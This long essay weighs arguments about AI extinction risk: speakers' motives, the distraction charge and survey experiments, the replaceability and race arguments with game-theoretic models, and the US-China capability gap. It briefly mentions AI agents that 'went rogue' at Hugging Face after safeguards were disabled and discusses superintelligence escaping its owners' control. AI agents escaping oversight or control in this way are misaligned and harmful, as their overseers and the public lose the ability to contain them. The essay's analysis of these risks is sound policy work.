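A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, in which case it should leave your estimate of the risk unchanged. Many critics go further and treat the motive as a reason to think AI is safe. That would follow only if executives were *more* likely to warn of extinction when there is no danger than when there is, which nobody has tried to show. The chemical company DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs when it came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

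A speaker's motives matter much less when listeners can check the argument. Hubinger gave the public little with which to check his figure of more than 10 per cent, so anyone who distrusts Anthropic may reasonably give it little weight. By contrast, the calculation behind instrumental convergence is right or wrong regardless of who does the algebra, and a critic has to attack one of its assumptions.

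Company claims about unreleased models fall somewhere in between. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, then released it without any disaster, according to The Straits Times. Readers who remember this have some reason to discount the next such announcement. But when Anthropic said in 2026 that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, outsiders could in principle test the claim by checking whether the flaws existed.

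Denying the danger can also be profitable. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. They also quote Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, who was sceptical of futuristic predictions and wanted full attention on AI's current problems. Meta was building large models at the time and had its own reasons to prefer that subject. A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, and this applies to Clegg's scepticism as much as to Altman's alarm.

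### Speakers who lost by speaking, and older warnings

One way to test the marketing theory is to look at people who paid a price for speaking. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers of AI. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, an episode Swoboda and colleagues cite. A company that thought all talk of danger was good publicity would have had little reason to do that. (It might still have wanted to choose which dangers the public heard about.)

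Leaving an AI company isn't always a sacrifice. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he seems to have had little need for podcast appearances.

The argument is older than the companies that some people think invented it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 about the drives that very different AI systems would share, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The science writer Philip Ball mentions Bostrom's book in a Prospect article whose subtitle describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed.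 He also makes a more defensible claim, that companies have taken advantage of a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Even if they have, that is no reason to think Good was wrong.

In July 2026 the programmer Robert O'Callahan signed a petition called Pacing The Frontier. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed because he agrees with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people who allege hidden motives are partly afraid, since it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. Like those critics, he is explaining the other side's opinion by its psychology, and the critics might be frightened and still be right about regulatory capture.

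Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also accepts that the best-known speakers are sincere, writing that Coxon was truly worried and that Hubinger acted in good faith. Talking Points Memo, itself critical of the industry, warned left-leaning critics that they were too quick to answer that the industry was just trying to scare people.

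### Who gets treated as an expert

Even if the speakers are sincere, working at an AI company may not make them good judges. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes in Prospect, laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Interviewers assume that whoever builds AI must know best what it will do to the world. Ball gives the example of Senator Bernie Sanders, who told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are worried.

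Ball and Bender have a good point here, and it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Suppose one AI researcher in ten believes that superintelligence is close and very dangerous, and that these believers are ten times as likely as the others to join a company founded on that belief. They will make up 53 per cent of its staff (1/(1 + 0.9)). A reporter who interviews the staff will find that most are worried, even if none of them learned anything alarming at work. Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment suggests that something like this does happen. A hundred worried employees of one company are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred researchers who reached the same view separately.

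Selection can also work the other way, because people who think the danger is extreme may refuse to join. Ball proposes challenging the framing rather than the numbers, which leaves out whether the warning is true. In Prospect's *Letters* (2026), Paul Dixon, a doctoral student at King's College London, replied that people should listen to insiders but insist that independent, democratic institutions do the judging. That works only if those institutions have enough access to check what insiders tell them.

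Ball's complaint about responsibility is more useful. He objects to reporters saying that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face, and to Amodei talking about agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. This language obscures the role of the engineers who turned off the safeguards and left a route to the internet open. But people can hold OpenAI responsible and still think the agents were dangerous.

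### The Distraction Argument

The best-known version of the distraction charge is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The harms it had in mind are real, and Jasleen Chaggar of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch lists several in her letter to Prospect. Facial recognition has led British shops to accuse and blacklist innocent customers, an algorithm for allocating livers has passed over young patients, and councils have suspended people's housing benefit because software flagged them for possible fraud.

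Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
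3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

They find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the increase and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are rich and powerful. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically false pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

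Swoboda and colleagues reply to premise 2 that attention isn't fixed, and that worry about one risk of AI may increase interest in the others. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction.

Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. One governor's decisions don't show what legislatures elsewhere would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a vetoed bill still takes up months of staff time. All of the evidence also predates the autumn of 2026, when extinction got far more attention. One author works for an institute that campaigns on existential risk, so a reader who judges Anthropic's claims by its motives has reason to judge theirs the same way.

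But people who call the warning a distraction need to show that talk of extinction caused the neglect. Chaggar's examples come from shops, hospitals and councils, and it isn't obvious that any of them would have behaved better if Coxon had kept quiet. Calling the warning a distraction also assumes that the danger is small. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to *Nature*, quotes the editorial's contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and "actual risks". If premises 1 to 4 are even moderately likely, extinction is an actual risk, and time spent on it isn't wasted. People therefore have to judge the premises before they can tell which subject is the distraction.

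### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction charge in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Nobody took part in more than one study.

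One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic. In Studies 1 and 3, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Studies 2 and 3, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be.

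| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, testing each one at the usual 5 per cent level would still be expected to produce three or four false positives.

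The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. People in Study 3 considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely, whatever they had read.

One result does favour the distraction charge. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected P-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 was larger and didn't replicate the drop, but its P-value implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points, so it can't rule out a small one. "We found no consistent sign of distraction" would have been a more accurate title than "do not distract".

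A bigger limitation is that survey participants don't have to choose between worries. They can rate both bias and extinction a nine. A parliamentary committee with twenty hearing days a year that spends five on extinction has fifteen left for everything else, however concerned its members are about both. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same problem. The participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from seeing months of front-page coverage. To find out whether lawmakers or funders neglect present harms, somebody would have to count hearings, bills and grants before and after a surge of alarm such as that of September 2026. They would also have to check which topics lost time or money, since the time might come from tax policy rather than facial recognition.

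### People rather than machines

A related reply is that people are the real danger. The GZERO Media article warns of people using AI for bad purposes. The Los Angeles Times reports that many AI researchers fear groups or nations using AI to wipe out their enemies more than they fear AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. Gebru says the real existential risk is the chief executives.

Swoboda and colleagues call the general form of this reply the *Argument from Human Frailty*. "Frailty" covers ignorance, carelessness and malice in the people who design, use or regulate AI.

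1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk that way.
4. They have good reason to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.
6. Therefore there is little need to do so.

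Swoboda and colleagues accept that better human conduct would prevent many serious harms, but reject the conclusion. Premise 1 is doubtful if "frailty" is defined narrowly, because several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If "frailty" covers any decision that ends badly, premise 1 is true of every technology and so is uninformative. Premise 5 fails because people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter. Engineers, for example, study metal fatigue even though human error is behind most bridge collapses. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, and that with a superintelligence they may get only one chance.

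The practical difference between the two dangers is who can safely have the machine. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of careful and decent people helps if bad actors are the only problem, but even those people would be in danger from a superintelligence that nobody can align. At Hugging Face, human carelessness and unwanted behaviour by machines occurred together, and a policy that dealt with only one would have left the other in place.

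### Why the makers continue

People who distrust the AI companies have a good challenge for them, stated in the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The computer scientist Cal Newport is angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses the companies of disregarding public safety and then bragging about it, and suggests that Congress should act.

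AI's makers don't necessarily disbelieve their own warnings just because they carry on building it. People often carry on with things they believe to be dangerous, as doctors who smoke do. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. She also points out that the people who bear most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. If she is right, the makers' behaviour is a reason to restrain them, not a reason to feel reassured about the technology. The makers themselves usually say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build it anyway.

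## The reply that someone else will build it anyway

On 10 September 2026, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He worried that America would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't "win AI". Three days later, he said the government could put up guardrails, but that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away" but didn't want America to lose its edge over China.

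JD Vance, the vice-president, had given a more troubled answer in May 2025. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a podcast episode, the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said "I don't know". He explained that if America paused and the People's Republic of China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He had read the paper by Douthat's previous guest, who had predicted imminent doom. He didn't think the American government was equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and he hoped Pope Leo would.

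Trump and Vance both brought up China. Trump had already dismissed the danger, so for him only the contest with China was at stake. Vance, who hadn't dismissed it, gave an answer that depended on whether China would pause too.

The people who build AI reason in a similar way, according to David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who works on AI safety. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of the companies are a few years from building something they are scared of. He said they would like somebody to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe anybody can. The record on openparliament.ca shows that he gave three reasons why they carry on: they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will", they want to make "tons of money", and some of them want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

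Krueger was describing other people's motives, which are hard to tell apart from outside. An executive who feared only a careless rival would welcome an enforceable agreement that stopped everyone from building advanced AI, but one who wanted the money, or wanted machines to replace humanity, would not.

### Three arguments that share a phrase

"Someone else will build it" can be the start of at least three arguments. A researcher deciding whether to take a job can use the replaceability argument:

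1. If I refuse to work on advanced AI, someone else will do the work.
2. They will do it as soon and as carefully as I would have.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to do the work.

A government or a company can use the race argument:

1. If we don't build superintelligence first, a worse actor will.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
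3. The builder will keep control of it.
4. We can't get the other side to stop as well.
5. So we should build it first.

And anyone at all can make the inevitability claim:

1. People can build superintelligence, and the rewards for building it are enormous.
2. Nobody can stop everyone who might want to.
3. So somebody will build it, whatever anyone decides.
4. So there is no point in trying to prevent it.

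People often switch between the replaceability, race and inevitability arguments, although the three don't fit together well. The replaceability argument holds only if it makes no difference who does the work, which contradicts the race argument's premise that it matters a great deal. An executive who says that somebody less careful would take over if the company stopped is making the race argument, though it sounds like a modest remark about being replaceable. The inevitability claim is also hard to reconcile with the race argument. If nobody can stop anybody from building advanced AI, the winner can't stop the loser from finishing a year later, unless the winner uses its AI to do it.

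### Glover's weapons scientist

The replaceability argument is much older than today's AI companies. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it at length in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), which opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

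If the excuse that someone else will do it anyway works for one person, it works for almost anyone. Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, and most people would reject the excuse in those cases. Yet Glover, who thought people should judge acts by their consequences, found it hard to refute.

Glover didn't think much of the obvious retort, "what if everyone did that?". He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the question must mention every fact that affects the result. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*, and the answer is that nothing would change. A cruder version of the question can do harm. A state in a nuclear stand-off might reason that the world would be better if everyone disarmed, then disarm alone and be destroyed.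 Vance has roughly this fear about a pause, and appeals to what everyone ought to do don't address it.

Glover had more hope for counting everything that depends on the scientist's choice, not only whether the weapon gets made. If he refuses, he can look for useful research instead, which his replacement probably wouldn't have done. Colleagues who respect him may think a little worse of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, perhaps planning to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to lie constantly, and Glover doubted that the scientist could easily confine the lying to one part of his life.

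Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good example of such side effects. Mason credits Coxon's departure, and his call for others to rethink their work, with pushing AI safety to the centre of national debate that week, even though the company could presumably find another researcher to replace him.

Most resignations don't make the news, and Glover recognised this too. He imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any prospect of another job, and conceded that the balance might favour taking the work. But he thought people underrate one kind of side effect, which he called a spiral. In a run on a currency, each person who abandons it makes others more anxious to do the same. Refusals might build on each other in the same way, if each one makes the next a little easier. Nobody can say in advance how many it takes to start a spiral, so a single refusal may achieve nothing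 or a great deal.

Glover also discussed harms that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a hundred beans in their bowl. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and reasons that nobody will notice one missing bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, equal to taking one whole lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility.

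The principle is a good answer to an engineer who says "my contribution is tiny", because ten thousand tiny contributions can add up to a dangerous machine. It doesn't answer "someone else will do it". If another bandit is waiting to take the bean I would have taken, the villager loses it either way.

Kagan (2011) describes a related puzzle in which a bad result occurs if enough people act in a certain way, yet no single person's act seems to affect it. Uncertainty about how many others have acted removes part of the puzzle. Suppose a company can start a dangerous project once it has a hundred specialists and, as far as I know, is equally likely to have any number from 0 to 99 already. There is then a 1 per cent chance that my joining would make the project possible. A 1 per cent chance of causing the whole harm is as bad, on average, as certainly causing a hundredth of it.

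Other philosophers reject the premise that only the outcome matters. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, retells Bernard Williams's case of George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. George knows that the next candidate would do the work with far more zeal. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because taking the job would betray his deepest commitments. Glover named this sort of view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live by that principle but didn't share it, because other people usually suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. George's refusal would not help the victims if it led to more and deadlier nerve gas.

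Someone who shares Williams's view can reject the replaceability argument straight away, but someone who shares Glover's has to work out what their refusal would change, and may be tempted to reason dishonestly. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, warns that people would use bad arguments of this kind to rationalise terrible behaviour. The salary, for example, gives an AI researcher a motive to conclude that taking the job makes no difference.

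### How replaceable a researcher is

MacAskill defends this kind of reasoning within limits. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the person who would otherwise have had the job would save nine, hiring the first worker saves one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs. MacAskill thinks it can be right for someone to work for a petrochemical company and give away most of her pay, provided she does no more damage than the next applicant would.

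MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill doesn't extend the defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing, and he admits that people in lucrative jobs may lose their ideals by working with colleagues who don't share them.

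His condition is harder to meet in AI than it looks. Companies try to hire the best candidate, so whoever gets the job will usually do it better than the runner-up would. That is a reason to refuse a job speeding up a project that might kill everyone, though it would be a reason to accept one at a charity. The nearest thing to a Schindler in AI may be a safety researcher inside one of the companies, such as Hubinger. He meets the condition only if his work reduces the danger more than it adds to it by helping the company build dangerous models sooner.

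The simple subtraction also leaves out the effects of my replacement's move. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that my replacement leaves another job, which somebody else has to fill, and that person leaves a job as well. My refusal might take a good engineer away from hospital software, which would be a loss, or from a rival AI company, which would move the danger from one company to another.

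The chain often ends with slightly less work getting done. When I refuse, the company may have to offer more pay to attract someone else, and at the higher pay it hires slightly fewer people. In the textbook model of a labour market, one person's withdrawal lowers employment by

*D* / (*S* + *D*)

jobs, where *S* is how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay and *D* is how strongly employers' demand does. If the two are equally responsive, half a job disappears. If a queue of equally good people is waiting at the current wage, *S* is enormous and almost nothing changes. So a junior programmer really may be close to replaceable. AI companies pay their top researchers so much because there is no such queue for them, which means that "someone else would do it" is least accurate for the people who contribute most.

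### A worked example of the race

The race argument concerns a whole country or company, and its force depends on how that country or company values different outcomes. The following scores are illustrative, because nobody has measured such things. Suppose a country scores the outcomes like this:

- We lead, and the AI stays under control: 100.
- Our rival leads, and the AI stays under control: 40.
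- Both sides hold back (mutual restraint): 80.
- The builder loses control of the AI, with catastrophic results: 0.

Let *d* be the chance that whoever builds the machine loses control of it. If both sides race and each is equally likely to win, the race is worth 70(1 − *d*) to us, since 70 is halfway between 100 and 40. If we abstain and the rival carries on, we get 40(1 − *d*). If we were certain to win, we would get 100(1 − *d*).

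| Chance of losing control (*d*) | We abstain alone | Both race | We are certain to win | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 56 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The race argument is right that racing beats abstaining alone at every value of *d* below 1 (at 1, both are worth nothing). Even someone who expects a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe would rather race than let the rival race alone, if those were the only choices and the risk were the same either way.

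But mutual restraint scores higher than the race at every value of *d*, including zero. When *d* is above 0.2, it also scores higher than a guaranteed American win. On these scores, a politician who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of losing control should prefer a deal with China to a guaranteed win.

The table also uses the same *d* whether one side builds or two do. A race probably raises *d*, because each side has less time for testing. Suppose a rival building alone would take enough care to lower *d* to 0.3. Abstaining is then worth 40 × 0.7, or 28. If racing pushes *d* above 0.6, it is worth less than 28, so abstaining is the better choice even if the rival goes ahead.

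That last result depends heavily on scoring a Chinese lead at 40. If a Chinese lead were as bad as extinction and scored 0, abstaining alone would be worth nothing, and racing would be better at any *d* below 1. Vance's word "enslaved" suggests a score well below 40. But mutual restraint would still be worth 80, so a country that dreads losing has more reason to want an agreement it can verify.

Whether we should hold back depends on the chance, *q*, that the rival will too. If we hold back, our expected payoff is 80*q* + 40(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). If we race, it is (1 − *d*)(100*q* + 70(1 − *q*)). Holding back is better only if *q* is above about 68 per cent when *d* is 0.3, 33 per cent when *d* is 0.5, and 9 per cent when *d* is 0.8. The more people fear the machine, the less they need to trust the rival, so it is those who are only mildly afraid who need inspectors.

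This arithmetic doesn't establish the value of *d*. The race argument assumes that the winner will keep control of its superintelligence but offers no evidence that people can align one, so it doesn't answer anyone who claims that they can't. Trump's slogan is true if *d* is near zero, as he apparently thinks. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, *d* is close to 1, so the bottom row of the table applies and beating China gains America nothing. Trump disagrees with them about premises 3 and 4 of the case for stopping, neither of which depends on the size of China's programme.

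ABC News reports that Trump also suggested that winning would help address the risks. This could be true, since a country that is far ahead can slow down and be careful without falling behind. But slowing down uses up some of that lead, and Trump said he wanted to keep the lead.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (*AI & Society*, 2016), models how a lead in the race to build AI affects caution. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI turns out well. Each team scores its own safe win as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's safe win as 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

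The result is easy to derive for two teams that know each other's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*.

1. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. So it will stay behind as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
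4. The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With total enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.4 but the teams mind losing only half as much, the chance falls to 20 per cent. In this model, a close race between bitter enemies is the most dangerous kind. That gives some support to people who want America to stay well ahead, but not to those who want it to go as fast as it can.

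But in the model, oddly, a team at total enmity with its rivals considers a rival's safe victory as bad as the end of the world. The teams also cannot agree to stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both of these things. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. The model also lets the loss from catastrophe exceed the gain from winning. In the worked example above, where catastrophe scores 0, a certain win with *d* at 0.15 is worth 85, slightly more than mutual restraint. If catastrophe scores −100, the same win is worth 70, which is less than mutual restraint.

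Depending on that cost, the gap between the two states and the size of the winner's advantage, they end up in one of four situations:

- *Safe Harmony:* catastrophe looks so costly that both sides pause.
- *Trust:* each side would pause if it were sure that the other would, and race if it weren't.
- *Subversion:* the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and takes it.
- *Preemption:* both race, even if they expect it to end badly, because they fear the other side's victory more. This is most likely when the two are neck and neck.

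Vance's answer to Douthat fits Trust and Trump's fits Preemption, though they lead the same government. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive, so a change of mind in the White House could change which situation applies even if the technology stayed the same. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller benefit. Some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

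Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they argue that it is growing as concern about AI rises. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and readers may want to allow for that when judging the choice of 15 per cent. The assumption that a pause is perfectly safe also helps their argument, but they report the Subversion case, which counts against it because a responsible leader can't end a race alone if the laggard is reckless enough.

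Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to use the race argument's own assumptions against it. Their title alludes to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants a race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. They grant both assumptions and argue that a state would then have to survive three dangers to win.

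One risk of a race is war. If China believed that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the machine was ready. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. America couldn't rely on secrecy either, because the project would be too big to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win the race, but then America couldn't be sure of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

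Another risk is loss of control. A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the machine would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. They add that such fast growth is when control should be hardest. Finally, even an obedient machine would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, so America might lose its liberal democracy by winning a race meant to protect it.

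They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back gives little assurance without enforcement. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. The worked example can be either, depending on *d*. When *d* is below 0.2, racing against a rival who has stopped is better than stopping too, because 100(1 − *d*) is more than 80. Above 0.2 it is worse, and the only reason to race is fear that the rival will.

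This is a good argument against anyone who expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world. It has less force against someone who wants an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman accept that America can pursue without racing to superintelligence. But someone who no longer seeks a decisive advantage loses most of the reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain such an advantage at all. A race for a decisive advantage is extremely dangerous, but coming second is bearable if there is no such advantage to win.

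Katzke and Futerman are less convincing when they say that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots, and they use the same kinds of chips for both. Inspection might even encourage risk-taking, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. Inspectors would ideally reveal whether a country is keeping its word without revealing how far it has got.

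In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts had asked the more basic question of whether people had good reason to call this an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off. She argued that if winning may well kill the winner, going slowly can be in a country's own interest. She relied less on formal results than the others did, but the case in which racing pushes *d* above 0.6 is an example of what she meant.

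### The claim that nobody can stop it

The inevitability claim could mean that somebody will build superintelligence soon or that somebody will build it eventually. The second may well be true, but delay could still help. MIRI wants a halt long enough for researchers to learn how to align superintelligence, and thirty years could give them enough time even if somebody then built it. To show that trying is pointless, one would have to show that nobody can delay it by a useful amount, which is a much bolder claim than that somebody will eventually build it.

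Krueger told the Canadian committee that company heads are wrong to think nobody can defuse the race. Building these systems takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of energy, and he said that if nobody could get them, the race couldn't continue at anything like its current pace. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, is even more optimistic. He says in Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) that slowing the frontier "ought not to be too hard", because only half a dozen companies have the resources to push it forward. An agreement among so few companies would be easier to police, but they may still be unwilling to sign one.

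Governments' willingness to hold back depends partly on what they believe about each other, so persuading them that a race is inevitable can help to cause one. In the worked example with *d* at 0.5, a government that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival holding back should hold back too. If its advisers convince it that a race is inevitable and it lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, it should race. The rival will then have been right to expect a race, even if it would have preferred to stop.

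## Whether others really would build it

If an American AI company stopped building advanced AI, the company that took its place would usually be another American one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a ranking from late November 2026 in which Anthropic's best public model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. If Anthropic stopped, these companies would take its place, and Congress could restrain them with a single law.

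The American government can't use that remedy, because its rival is China. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested no other country came close to the United States and China. So the race argument depends on how far behind Chinese companies are, and on what they would do if American companies slowed down.

### How far behind Chinese companies are

Since 2023, American companies have built every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. That gap had been six to ten months for most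 of 2025. Trump claimed a bigger lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind Anthropic's best on a benchmark called LiveBench, with 81.1 points against 83.4. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The difference in points doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese model is, because once the best models get most of a test right, the leader has little room to pull further ahead on it.

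Harder tests separate the models more clearly. In July the British institute and its American counterpart measured how well Kimi K3, then the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could attack software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results, along with those for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
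|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting known browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target (of 41) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what customers can get them to do. A government that fears Chinese AI as a weapon should care more about results like these than about LiveBench.

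### How much slowing the lead allows

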